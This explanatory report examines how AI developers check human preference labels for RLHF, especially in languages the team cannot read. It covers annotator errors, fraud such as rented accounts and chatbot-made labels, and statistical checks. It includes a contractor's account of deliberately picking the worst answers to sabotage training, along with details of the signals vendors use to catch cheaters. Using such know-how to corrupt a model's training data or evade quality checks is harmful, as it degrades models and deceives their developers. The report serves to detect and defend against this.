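# Quality assurance of preference labels in languages the research team cannot read

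## How are preference labels checked when the team can read them?

A preference label is a human judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. AI developers collect tens of thousands of these labels to train chat assistants through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The finished assistant tends to favour what the labellers favoured, so developers need to check the quality of the labels. Researchers can check English labels by reading the answers themselves, but they have to rely on indirect evidence for the many languages that nobody on the team knows. This report covers English first because the methods are simple and the figures are public.

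### One label, and what happens to it

A user asks a model, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer goes through a list of factors in 356 words, starting with style. The other says in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. An annotator, a person who labels preferences for pay or as a volunteer, reads both and records a choice, such as "second answer, slightly better". *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair, from the public dataset MultiPref, as an example of annotators disagreeing.

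Labels like this one train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number scoring an answer. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the better answer already leads by 2, a correct label barely changes the scores, while a wrong one changes them about seven times as much in the opposite direction. Scattered mistakes therefore shrink the gap between good and bad answers. A consistent mistake, such as picking the longer answer without reading it, is worse because the reward model learns it as a preference.

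In the last stage, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way. About 40 annotators did the labelling. The reward model learned from rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the annotators' judgments, including bad ones, can affect training on answers they never saw. Annotators preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

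### From lab to vendor to annotator

Labs often buy labels through vendors, companies that recruit and manage annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this process for an NVIDIA dataset. The researchers took their multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered, and generated two answers per prompt, each with a different model from a pool of 17. The vendor Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, science and coding parts, and another vendor, Translated, supplied them for the multilingual part, about 8,000 samples in 13 languages. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them compared each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, or marked neither as valid. They also wrote a short reason in English.

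The researchers send out text in thirteen languages and get back a number and a reason written in a sentence or two of English. They have the files throughout, but if they don't know the language, the English reason is the only writing in them they can understand. The vendor can read the rest only if it employs speakers of the language. Only the annotator's job requires reading it, and the annotator's work is what needs checking.

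The choice of vendor may affect the labels. In the three parts that Scale AI managed, the combined labels cluster around a clear "better" for one side or the other, while in Translated's part they cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators to judge more or less boldly, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers really were closer in quality. Someone who reads Korean could make fair progress on this question for the Korean pairs in an afternoon.

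The American union CWA describes longer chains, in which tech companies subcontract data work through many suppliers and online platforms. One of its members works for the vendor Telus, rating search quality for Google products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks that workers on data work platforms do for the company, and notes that the model's output quality varies by language. For the earlier Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as naming data-labeling services and paid contractors among its sources of training data.

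### Checking English labels by reading them

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes their quality control in unusual detail. They knew that annotators' judgments could differ from their own, because in an earlier project annotators had approved of summaries that the researchers read and thought fairly poor.

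The research team started by doing many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few annotators, discussed disagreements with them, and drafted instructions for a larger group. New annotators worked through a shared set of pairs, and for some pairs they immediately saw which summary the researchers had picked and why. The team kept the annotators who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, most pairs went to a single annotator, but 10 to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, and the researchers occasionally relabelled pairs to measure their agreement with each annotator. Most batches also compared summaries from the same baseline model with human-written ones, so that the team could use changes in the results to detect changes in the annotators' standards. The team also ran a chat room, held office hours, and occasionally discussed contested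 pairs with annotators by video call.

Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates on several tests, including agreement with the researchers' own rankings, which had a soft cutoff of 75%. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did much less checking for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They spot-checked what annotators wrote to the model, guessing that people who write well and hold interesting conversations would also judge answers well. They did not filter anyone on the labels. When they later compared labels on about 320 pairs, they found what they called poor agreement.

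The figures below come from English or almost entirely English data and from models that were replaced long ago. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time.

| Study | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers, on one subset | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers, estimate for all training data | 73% |
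| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with one another, on the same subset | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with one another, in the training data | 72% |
| Bai and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | about 63% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators with one another, screened group | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators with one another, separate unscreened group | 77.3% |

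The researchers on the summary project agreed with one another no more often than the annotators agreed with them, so 100% agreement was not a realistic target. In Ouyang and colleagues' project, the group that had skipped the screening test agreed more than the group that had passed it, so high agreement is not proof of skill. Agreement also depends heavily on how difficult the comparisons are. Stiennon and colleagues saw rates from about 65% for their weakest annotators on the hardest pairs to about 85% for their strongest on the easiest. Bai and colleagues' annotators judged open-ended conversations, so their 63% agreement doesn't show that they were worse at the job than people comparing short summaries.

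It is also unclear how much low agreement harms the reward model. On the summary project, taking the majority vote of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but dropping the annotators who agreed less often did not improve the reward model. Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did, presumably because training on many people's choices averages out some of their mistakes.

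The same agreement rate can come from very different error rates. If every pair has a right answer and two people each find it 84% of the time, independently, they will agree on about 73% of pairs, even though each has a 16% error rate. They will also agree on about 73% if neither ever makes a mistake, but only 46% of pairs have an answer everyone accepts and people split evenly by taste on the rest.

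### Errors and honest disagreements

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an error as a label given for an invalid reason, which means the annotator was sloppy, misunderstood the instructions or ran into a technical fault. It treats other differences between annotators as legitimate variation.

One of Stiennon and colleagues' hard cases illustrates this variation. A woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. Summary A covers her worries about the dresses and the bridal party, but adds a doubt about whether to try dresses on at all, which she never explicitly expresses. Summary B is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this example to show a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, and it is hard to call either choice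 a mistake.

Such splits are common. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. They then read samples of the split pairs to find the causes. Different preferences about length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and unclear prompts in about a fifth of each. Mistakes in the answers, which some annotators miss and others forgive, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. By their count, factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. These shares are approximate, because they rest on the researchers' own reading of small samples and the researchers agreed only moderately with one another about the causes. The broader finding that most splits don't come from carelessness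 seems sound enough for these datasets.

Using more qualified annotators doesn't eliminate disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental-health experts disagreed about AI answers because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares ordinary crowdworkers with screened experts on the same MultiPref pairs and finds large disagreement between the two groups on individual items. A lab that relies on experts is therefore still choosing whose preferences count.

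*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators who have no preference between two responses but pick one because the task requires it. They aren't necessarily careless, but their labels carry no information. One symptom is that the same person answers differently when asked again. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) examined how annotators read. Re-reading was associated with agreement, and long, looping reading paths with disagreement. These are tendencies across a dataset and would not reliably classify a single disputed label.

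*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points out that major public preference datasets keep either one annotator's label or a single consensus label for each pair. Much of the disagreement between annotators is therefore never visible. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models score pairs that annotators disagreed on about as decisively as pairs they all agreed on.

Quality control has to separate errors from differences in taste, so that a lab neither dismisses careful annotators with minority tastes nor keeps paying careless ones. In English, a researcher can read the pair and the annotator's reason, and ask the annotator if the dispute is still unclear. When Stiennon and colleagues' researchers discussed comparisons with one another, their agreement rose to about 95%. This suggests that many of their disagreements came from oversights or unstated criteria, though colleagues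 also give way to each other in conversation.

### What a team loses when nobody reads the language

If the necklace question were in Tamil and nobody on the team spoke Tamil, the researchers could not tell whether the long answer was thoughtful, stilted or nonsense. They therefore could not judge whether "second answer, slightly better" was a sensible label. They also could not tell whether the labeler spoke Tamil.

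Almost every check used for English depends on researchers being able to read the language. When they can't, they have no labels of their own to compare with the annotators', so they can't measure researcher–annotator agreement. They also can't show a new annotator the right choice and explain it. Even Bai and colleagues' light method fails, because it depended on researchers noticing which annotators wrote well. Researchers can still measure agreement among annotators, but as the arithmetic above shows, this can't distinguish errors from differences in taste.

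Annotators sometimes label text in languages they do not know. Ouyang and colleagues generally told annotators to skip items outside their expertise, but mention in a footnote that some used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they did not speak. These labels look the same in the data as any others. Srinivasan and Choi (2022), who gathered politeness ratings in nine languages for *TyDIP*, admit that ensuring quality is hard, "especially when we do not have in-house native speaker to inspect".

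Some developers have avoided human labels altogether. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) used an existing reward model to label pairs in 23 languages, because good preference data barely existed in many languages and was expensive to collect. This removes doubts about human annotators, but someone still has to check whether the reward model's labels are accurate in those languages.

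Labs that do use human annotators have several indirect checks to draw on:

- Traces and metadata, such as the time an annotator spends on each pair, can expose work that nobody could have done properly.
- Back-translation, which turns the text into a language the team reads, lets researchers inspect a version of the pair for themselves.
- Agreement among raters of the same language shows whether they reach the same choices more often than chance would produce.
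- A lead annotator, a fluent speaker whom the lab trusts, can screen and correct the other annotators' labels and report on their work.
- A judge model, a language model that compares the two answers itself, can flag labels that look wrong.
- Tests of the trained model can show whether the assistant improved in the language after training on the labels.
- An audit, in which independent fluent speakers re-examine a random sample of labels, comes closest to the English method, but the lab has to find those speakers outside the team and has no direct way to check them either.

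## What errors and fraud get into the labels?

Suppose a lab sends the necklace question out in Tamil, and the researcher who opens the file sees the same entry from five annotators, "second answer, slightly better". The first annotator read both answers carefully and preferred the short one. The second also read them, but thought the instructions put brevity above everything else. The third speaks Tamil and clicked without reading. The fourth knows no Tamil and asked a chatbot to choose. The fifth copied the fourth.

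An honest error occurs when an annotator reads the answers and tries to judge them, but misses something or misunderstands the task. Low effort means the annotator could judge the answers but doesn't bother. Fraud is deception about who made the label or how. An annotator may pretend to read the language, give the work to a chatbot or translator against the rules, work under another person's name, or copy a colleague. These categories overlap, since a tired but conscientious annotator may use a chatbot for one hard pair.

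A single label almost never reveals an error or fraud. Traces, if there are any, appear across many labels from the same person or group.

| Fault | Kind | What someone who can't read the text is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Missed grammar fault | Honest error | Ordinary labels with sensible reasons |
| Unfamiliar dialect | Honest error | Ordinary labels, with extra disagreement on some prompts |
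| Misread instructions | Honest error | Labels that lean steadily one way, or reverse other people's choices |
| Random choices | Low effort | A believable mix of labels, perhaps with vague reasons or very quick work |
| Always the first answer | Low effort | A long run of the same position, obvious once somebody counts |
| Annotator doesn't speak the language | Fraud | Choices that follow length or layout, or look random |
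| Chatbot or translator did the work | Fraud | Steady choices and fluent English reasons |
| Sold or shared account | Fraud | A good test result, then perhaps a sudden change in speed or habits |
| Copying within a group | Fraud | Several annotators who agree unusually often |

### Honest errors

Honest errors are the least documented of these faults, partly because finding one requires a second person who reads the language well. For example, a German answer might contain "der Mädchen" instead of the correct "das Mädchen" (the girl). A native speaker would notice the mistake, but an annotator who learned German as an adult might miss it and prefer the answer, noting reasonably that it was more complete than the other one. The note would be true and the label would look normal, but the reward model would learn to score the faulty German highly.

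Dialect causes a different problem. A vendor may recruit "Arabic speakers" and give an Egyptian annotator an answer written in Moroccan Arabic, which she finds odd or partly misunderstands. Her low rating may accurately reflect how the answer reads in Cairo but be a bad guide to what a user in Casablanca wants. If other annotators disagree with her, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste to the research team. If everyone in the language pod (the group of annotators who label one language) comes from Cairo, the team won't see a disagreement.

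Misread instructions are sometimes easier to spot. If careful annotators agree with one another on 73% of pairs, someone who reads the scale backwards will agree with them on only 27%, far below chance. A milder misunderstanding, such as rewarding formal language when the lab wanted natural language, skews the labels only slightly, and the skew could just as well reflect the annotator's own preference.

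Poor training probably makes these errors common. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The workers were judging their own training, and the survey didn't measure error rates, but inadequately trained workers are unlikely to apply a lab's instructions consistently.

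### Low effort

An annotator who always picks the first answer is easy to catch. The harm he does depends on how the lab ordered the answers. If software shuffles them, his choices are unrelated to the content and only add noise. If one model's answers always come first, he votes for that model every time, and the reward model can learn to favor its style. An annotator who clicks at random is harder to catch, because over a few hundred pairs his mix of labels looks much like honest work.

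Most low-effort annotators probably answer some questions in earnest. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, describe the typical cheat as someone who puts real effort into some questions and gives random answers or a language model's answers to the rest. An annotator who picks the better answer 84% of the time when reading, but reads only half the pairs and guesses on the others, will be right on about 67% of them overall. That person is hard to distinguish from an honest annotator with weaker judgment or harder pairs.

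An anonymous contractor who has trained models for several AI companies told the journalist Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that on some tasks they would "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly", and on others they deliberately chose the worst answer to sabotage the training. Sabotage takes as much reading as honest work and does more damage than random choice. If the contractor can identify the better answer 84% of the time, only 16% of the sabotaged labels are right, compared with half of the random ones. This is a single account, so it doesn't show how common either practice is.

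### People who do not speak the language

The largest public test of whether online workers know the languages they claim is *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Pavlick, Post and colleagues, 2014). The researchers posted paid translation tasks in 100 languages on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They didn't rely on a survey because they expected many workers to skip it, and nobody could verify the answers.

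For each language, the researchers took the 10,000 most frequent words from its most-viewed Wikipedia articles. Workers earned $0.15 for translating a set of ten words into English, with each word shown in three example sentences. The researchers had no translation for eight of the words. The other two were control words, whose translations they had collected automatically from the links between Wikipedia's language editions. An exact match with the known translation counted as correct. If the answer differed, three other workers, who needed to know only English, judged whether it meant the same thing as the known translation. These workers also had to pass a check using control pairs. Over three and a half months, 5,281 people completed 256,604 translation tasks.

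Pavlick and colleagues used the control words to score Tamil speakers without knowing Tamil. They averaged each worker's results, then averaged across workers, so that a few very active people would not dominate a language's score. They also located each worker by IP address and compared the location with a list of countries where people speak the language. More than half of the workers did at least one task in a language that few people around them were likely to speak. Some of these workers were surely migrants or language learners, so location alone is weak evidence that a worker doesn't know a language.

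The researchers set no pass mark, so the study has no overall failure rate. The scores for individual languages differ enormously:

| Language | Score of workers in plausible countries | Score of workers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 87% (101 workers) | 96% (3) |
| Malayalam | 76% (234) | 83% (2) |
| Arabic | 74% (60) | 60% (45) |
| Irish | 74% (54) | 71% (47) |
| Sindhi | 19% (96) | 6% (9) |
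| Breton | 17% (3) | 18% (89) |
| Russian | 15% (67) | 12% (27) |
| Amharic | 14% (16) | 1% (99) |

Amharic is the clearest case of workers claiming a language they don't know. Ninety-nine people outside the countries where Amharic speakers were expected, 70 of them in India, took paid work in the language and got almost nothing right. The Russian results are harder to interpret because workers in Russia, Moldova and the United States also did badly. A fault in the control words seems at least as likely an explanation as many workers falsely claiming to know Russian.

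In Irish, the 47 workers outside the expected countries scored nearly as well as the workers in Ireland, Britain and the United States, even though 36 of the 47 were in India. Pavlick and colleagues considered this implausible and attributed it to online translation tools.

The researchers had tried to prevent copying by displaying the words as images, so that nobody could paste them into a translator, although a worker with the right keyboard could still type them in. They then ran all the words through Google Translate for the 51 languages it covered and measured how often each worker gave exactly the same translation. Honest workers would sometimes match Google, since it was usually right. Workers who never matched it were probably submitting random text, which the control words caught. The control words could not catch workers who copied Google's correct translations, so the researchers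 removed everyone whose overlap was above 70%, which was 500 workers, or about 9% of the workforce. Every score in the table comes from the remaining workers, and the Irish result suggests that some of them had also copied.

The 9% depends on the cutoff the researchers chose, and it shouldn't be read as a fraud rate for today's vendors, which may test their annotators more strictly than an open marketplace did. People who didn't know the language were also easier to detect in that study than they are in preference labelling. A person with no Amharic can't guess the English for an Amharic word, but when choosing between two Amharic answers they have an even chance of picking the better one, and a higher chance if the better one is longer or neater. If honest annotators match a trusted speaker on 73% of pairs, replacing one in ten of them with someone who can't read the language lowers the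 match rate only to about 71%.

### Labels from a chatbot

Annotators could use Google Translate to look up a word. Now an annotator who doesn't speak the language, or who does but is tired, can have a chatbot read both answers, choose one, and write the justification in English.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, hired Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts. The researchers estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognize synthetic text. But summarizing is a tempting task to hand to a language model, and the researchers warned that the figure might not apply to other work.

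Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked the people who collect such data. Of 100 researchers who had gathered free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Their commonest clues were a machine-like style and suspiciously fast work, each mentioned by 64% of those 44. About a third had seen different workers submit very similar text. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed it more often than newer ones, so some of the others may have missed it. (Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.)

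The best measurement so far gives a much lower number. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) persuaded 408 workers on the research platform Prolific to donate their ChatGPT histories and work records. All of them lived in the United States, Britain or Canada and used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers matched the chats by time to 712,930 submissions. Sixty-eight percent of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 1% of the submissions involved it, and that share had not risen in more than three years.

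Twenty-one workers, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the chatbot-assisted submissions, so the average can understate the problem in a single language. One such worker in a pod of eight could supply an eighth of that language's labels. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, and 55% involved something subjective or personal, such as a preference or an evaluation. Prolific's own detector covers only open-ended questions. Its clients paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and instructions clearly prohibiting AI.

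The 1% figure may be too low, since three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services, whose records Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. It may also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because all the donors used ChatGPT regularly. The donors came from three mainly English-speaking countries. Someone who has taken on Amharic work without knowing Amharic has a much stronger reason to ask a chatbot, and no comparable study has measured chatbot use in that situation.

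A label made this way looks normal. Zhang, Pang and colleagues point out that detectors of machine-written text need text, and a choice on a six-step scale contains none. The written reason does contain text, but it can mislead in both directions. For example, an annotator with excellent Tamil and weak English might judge the pair herself and have a chatbot polish her English. Her reason would then look machine-written even though the label was her own judgment.

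Cox obtained internal instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. Reviewers may not use AI-detection software, which the document calls unreliable, or AI translation. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work, judge the overall pattern, and don't tell the suspected person what made them suspicious. The vendor Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. One contractor had seen people lose the job for it "all the time", which is evidence that the rule is enforced and that people often try to break it.

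### Accounts that change hands

Vendors usually test a person once and then assign work to an account. If someone else takes over the account, the test result no longer applies to the person doing the labelling.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a trade in annotator accounts, mostly on Facebook and WhatsApp. Outlier, owned by Scale AI, sets pay by country, so an account registered in Spain or Canada can earn far more than one in Kenya or India. Some sellers offer verified accounts outright, while some registered owners rent theirs out and split the earnings. A Kenyan worker told the reporters that the Canadian owner of his account let him keep 50%. One seller asked $25 for an Indian account, which pays little.

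It is hard to say how much of this trade is real. One seller asked $70 for an Outlier account, demanded another $30 once paid, then asked for $50 more and never delivered. The man who claimed to produce ten false accounts a day was advertising, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Outlier did not answer the reporters' specific questions, but said that every contributor passes an identity check and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. One coordinator complained that the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts, so the checks evidently catch some of them.

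That coordinator managed a team. If several members of one team label the same pair under different names, a lab that believes it has three independent opinions may have only one, and such copying inflates agreement. AlgorithmWatch describes a less organized kind of sharing, in which relatives take turns on one account and appear in the records as a single annotator with irregular habits.

A false location breaks a platform's rules, but it doesn't show whether the annotator can label well. After Outlier's sister platform Remotasks closed in Kenya in March 2024, many experienced annotators lost legitimate access to the work, and the reporters suspect this is why so many of the people who answered their advertisement were Kenyan. *How TikTok Killed the Outlier AI Hustle* (Ukoh, 2026), a short opinion piece, describes Nigerian freelancers who had quietly worked around Outlier's country restrictions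 for months. After social media videos publicized the method, the company demanded identity documents and froze thousands of accounts, including those of veteran annotators. The worrying case for a lab is a person who rents an Italian account to label Italian text but can't read it. The records don't distinguish that person from an Italian speaker who uses such an account from Nairobi.

### The Scale AI documents

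*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarizes internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained in 2025 about Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. The documents concern Bulba Experts, a programme that was supposed to employ specialists to help train Google's AI systems. The programme was not specifically for non-English work, and a former manager complained that contributors were often not native English speakers.

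According to the documents, contributors flooded the programme with what the company called spam: gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Former workers said that many spammers got paid anyway and that some disguised their location to return after the company removed them. One former contributor said the company hired people indiscriminately. Clients asked for people with particular degrees, but the former manager said nobody verified the degrees, and recalled the company's allocation team once adding 800 spammers to a single team.

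The company's countermeasures were blunt. It advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect chatbot text. It also sent memos telling staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban excludes some honest workers from an English project, but on a Swahili or Urdu project it would exclude many of the people able to do the job.

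Scale AI's spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed safeguards that detected and removed spam before anything reached customers. The former manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down. They could both be partly right, since a vendor can catch much of the spam and still deliver some, and a count of the spam it caught doesn't show how much it missed. Google could at least read the English it received, but a lab with no Tamil reader would have to trust the vendor.

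Accusations of cheating can also be wrong. Business Insider found dozens of Scale AI's project files open to anyone with the link. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, they included lists of workers suspected of cheating and a list of workers the company had "mistakenly banned". A mistaken ban is a serious error in a small pod because it removes a good annotator and may leave the lab with only the people who disagreed with her.

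### Pay and time pressure

Annotators often explain shortcuts by the conditions of the work. The contractor who admitted to Cox that they had used AI on OpenAI projects said, "I just needed a little boost," and described the work as joyless. In the Communications Workers of America survey, the median wage was $15 an hour. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Annotators in that position earn less when they take the time to think carefully about a pair.

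Time limits can also lead to errors. Some employers assign an estimated time to each task, and more than half of the workers who had such estimates felt they were often too short to do the task accurately. Long answers in a difficult dialect take longer to judge, so a limit set for an average pair will do the most damage on the pairs that need the most attention. Time limits also make one of the lab's clues less reliable, since an honest annotator hurrying to meet a target can look much like one who isn't reading.

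Reports from other countries describe similar grievances. *New Report by AFP* (Casilli) reproduces a news agency story in which a worker named Fuentes says an employer failed to pay her about $900 for three months' work after changing payroll software. Kenyan labellers in the same story say Remotasks cut them off without paying what it owed. Remotasks' parent company replied that it had paid for all completed tasks and closed accounts because of rule violations. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Ciraolo, 2026) covers a report that accuses Outlier of luring people with false promises of well-paid, flexible work, then underpaying and tracking them.

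Higher pay might reduce careless work, but it also makes an account more valuable to someone who isn't authorized to use it. Sehgal and colleagues also found in Prolific records that chatbot use was more common on better-paid submissions, after adjusting for task length and several other factors. Perhaps those tasks were harder or involved more writing.

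## What can be checked without reading the language?

A lab with no Tamil reader still has information about its Tamil annotators. The labelling software can record which answer each person chose, where that answer appeared on the screen, how long the choice took, and whether the person typed or pasted the written reason. The vendor knows who registered the account and roughly where the connection comes from. These records can reveal people who didn't do the work, but they are much less useful for judging how well the others did it.

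The thresholds below are starting points based on arithmetic or common sense, not published standards. Crossing one is a reason to look more closely at an annotator's work, but not to dismiss the annotator.

| Check | Signal | When to look closer | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identification | Annotator prefers answers in the wrong language | 3 times in 20 such pairs | The user asked for a translation, or the software misread a dialect |
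| Time against length | Labels arrive too fast, or long pairs take no longer than short ones | Twice the pod's usual speed, or no rise over 100 pairs | Many answers were visibly broken, or slow work cuts the annotator's pay |
| Pasted text | The whole reason appears in one step | More than half of 50 reasons | Annotator drafts elsewhere or translates her own words |
| Identical reasons | Two people submit the same sentence | The same ten words in a row on three pairs | Both borrowed a phrase from the instructions |
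| First position | Annotator picks the first answer far more or less than half the time | Outside 40–60% over 200 shuffled pairs | The software failed to shuffle |
| Swapped repeats | Annotator picks the same position after the answers trade places | 15 of 50 pairs | The answers were almost equally good |
| Location | Connection comes from an unexpected country, or accounts share a device | Repeated mismatches, or any shared device | Annotator has emigrated, or siblings share a computer |
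| Identity | Face doesn't match the registered document | A second failed attempt | Old photograph or poor camera |

### Times, reasons and positions

The two necklace answers total 409 words. Someone reading English at about 240 words a minute needs roughly 1 minute 40 seconds to read them, so an annotator who submits a label after ten seconds would have had to read about 2,450 words a minute. Word counts don't carry over well to other languages, because Finnish often uses one word where English uses several, and Thai is written without spaces between words. Counting characters and comparing annotators with others in the same language pod is safer.

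The team can also check whether annotators spend longer on longer texts. An annotator who waits a minute before every click has a normal average time, but spends as long on 50 words as on 500.

Pay rules can also make people work fast. In Laura Carrer's article *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, Outlier workers described tasks with time limits of around twenty minutes and half pay for anyone who overran. One former worker rushed because several people could see the same batch of tasks, and others would take the next one if she was slow.

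Pasted explanations are weak evidence of misconduct on their own. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, annotators explained their choices in English whatever language they were judging, so a Korean annotator with shaky English would have a good reason to write in Korean, translate the text and paste it. Identical explanations are stronger evidence if they are long and specific. Many people will write "the second answer is shorter", but if three people object that the second answer "forgets that the recipient may be allergic to silver", the lab should ask whether they worked together.

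The test for position preference requires software that shows the answers in random order. The better answer then comes first about half the time, so a careful annotator should pick the first answer on about half the pairs. Someone who reads only half the pairs and clicks the first answer on the rest will pick it about 75% of the time. Over 200 pairs, about one careful annotator in 170 will, by chance, pick the first answer at least 60% or at most 40% of the time. A lab that uses those limits to check 500 people should expect about three false alarms.

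### Fifty swapped repeats

Suppose an annotator labels 50 pairs of answers, then labels them again a few weeks later with the answers in the opposite order. If she picks the same position as before on every pair, all 50 of her new labels contradict her old ones.

An annotator clicking at random has a one-in-two chance of repeating her position on any one pair. She would do it on about 25 of the 50, and usually on between 18 and 32. The probability of doing it on all of them is

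(1/2)^50 ≈ 1 in 1.1 quadrillion

The annotator chose the same position after the lab swapped the two answers, which rules out random clicking. It also rules out a stable preference between the answers, because she would then have changed position to choose the same answer again. The lab can be 95% confident that she would repeat her position on at least 94% of similar pairs.

The next step is to check which positions she chose. If she picked the first answer every time, she was almost certainly ignoring the content. Her labels are then worthless, but they don't show that she can't read Tamil, since a bored native speaker could produce the same record. If she picked the first answer on about half the pairs and the second on the rest, the most likely cause is a software error, because nobody remembers 50 positions for weeks. The software may have swapped the answers in the lab's file but not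 on her screen. In that case, she saw the same display twice and made the same choice both times, so her labels were perfectly consistent.

Honest annotators won't score zero either. Someone who has a firm preference on 80% of pairs and guesses on the rest will pick the same position twice on about five of the 50. That is well below the threshold of 15, and a random clicker falls below 15 less than once in 700 tries. But if the pairs are so close that honest annotators guess on 40% of them, about 6% of those annotators will reach 15. The lab should therefore use pairs on which other annotators clearly agreed.

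Passing a swapped-repeat test is weaker evidence than failing one, because the test measures whether a person would make the same choice again, and people can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct judgment. An annotator who always picks the longer answer will pass every time, since swapping the answers doesn't change which is longer. So will someone who reads the scale backwards, or a learner of German who keeps missing the same grammatical fault. Someone who gives every pair to a chatbot will probably pass most of the time too.

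### Why language identification struggles

A language identifier is a program that guesses which language a text is in, often from short sequences of letters. It can find the pairs in which a model answered a Tamil question in English. An annotator who keeps preferring the English answers probably isn't reading them. Running the identifier on the reasons annotators give for their choices is useful only if they write them in the language they are judging.

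Language identification programs have little trouble telling German from Japanese, but they struggle with smaller languages and close relatives. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined five large collections of web text that had been sorted with such programs. Much of the text labelled Shona, a language of Zimbabwe and Mozambique, was Kinyarwanda, from Rwanda and Uganda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian was Twi, from Ghana. A program can only name languages it was trained to recognize, so it assigns text in any other language to whichever of those looks most similar.

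The researchers tested one widely used language identifier, CLD3, on sentences that people had already checked, and its average precision was only 40.6%. They then filtered the worst collections with a stronger neural identifier, which raised the median share of good text from 13.8% to 43.9% but discarded 77.5% of the good sentences. A lab that used such a filter on labels could suspect honest annotators because the filter had rejected the good Lingala text they preferred.

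These programs date from 2021 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better, but some of the difficulty comes from the languages themselves. A short sentence can be identical in Serbian and Croatian, and Kreutzer and colleagues found a collection with separate labels for Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian and "Serbo-Croatian". The code for Arabic formally covers every dialect, so a check for "Arabic" will pass an answer in Moroccan Arabic even if it is sent to an annotator in Cairo.

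### What non-speakers can see

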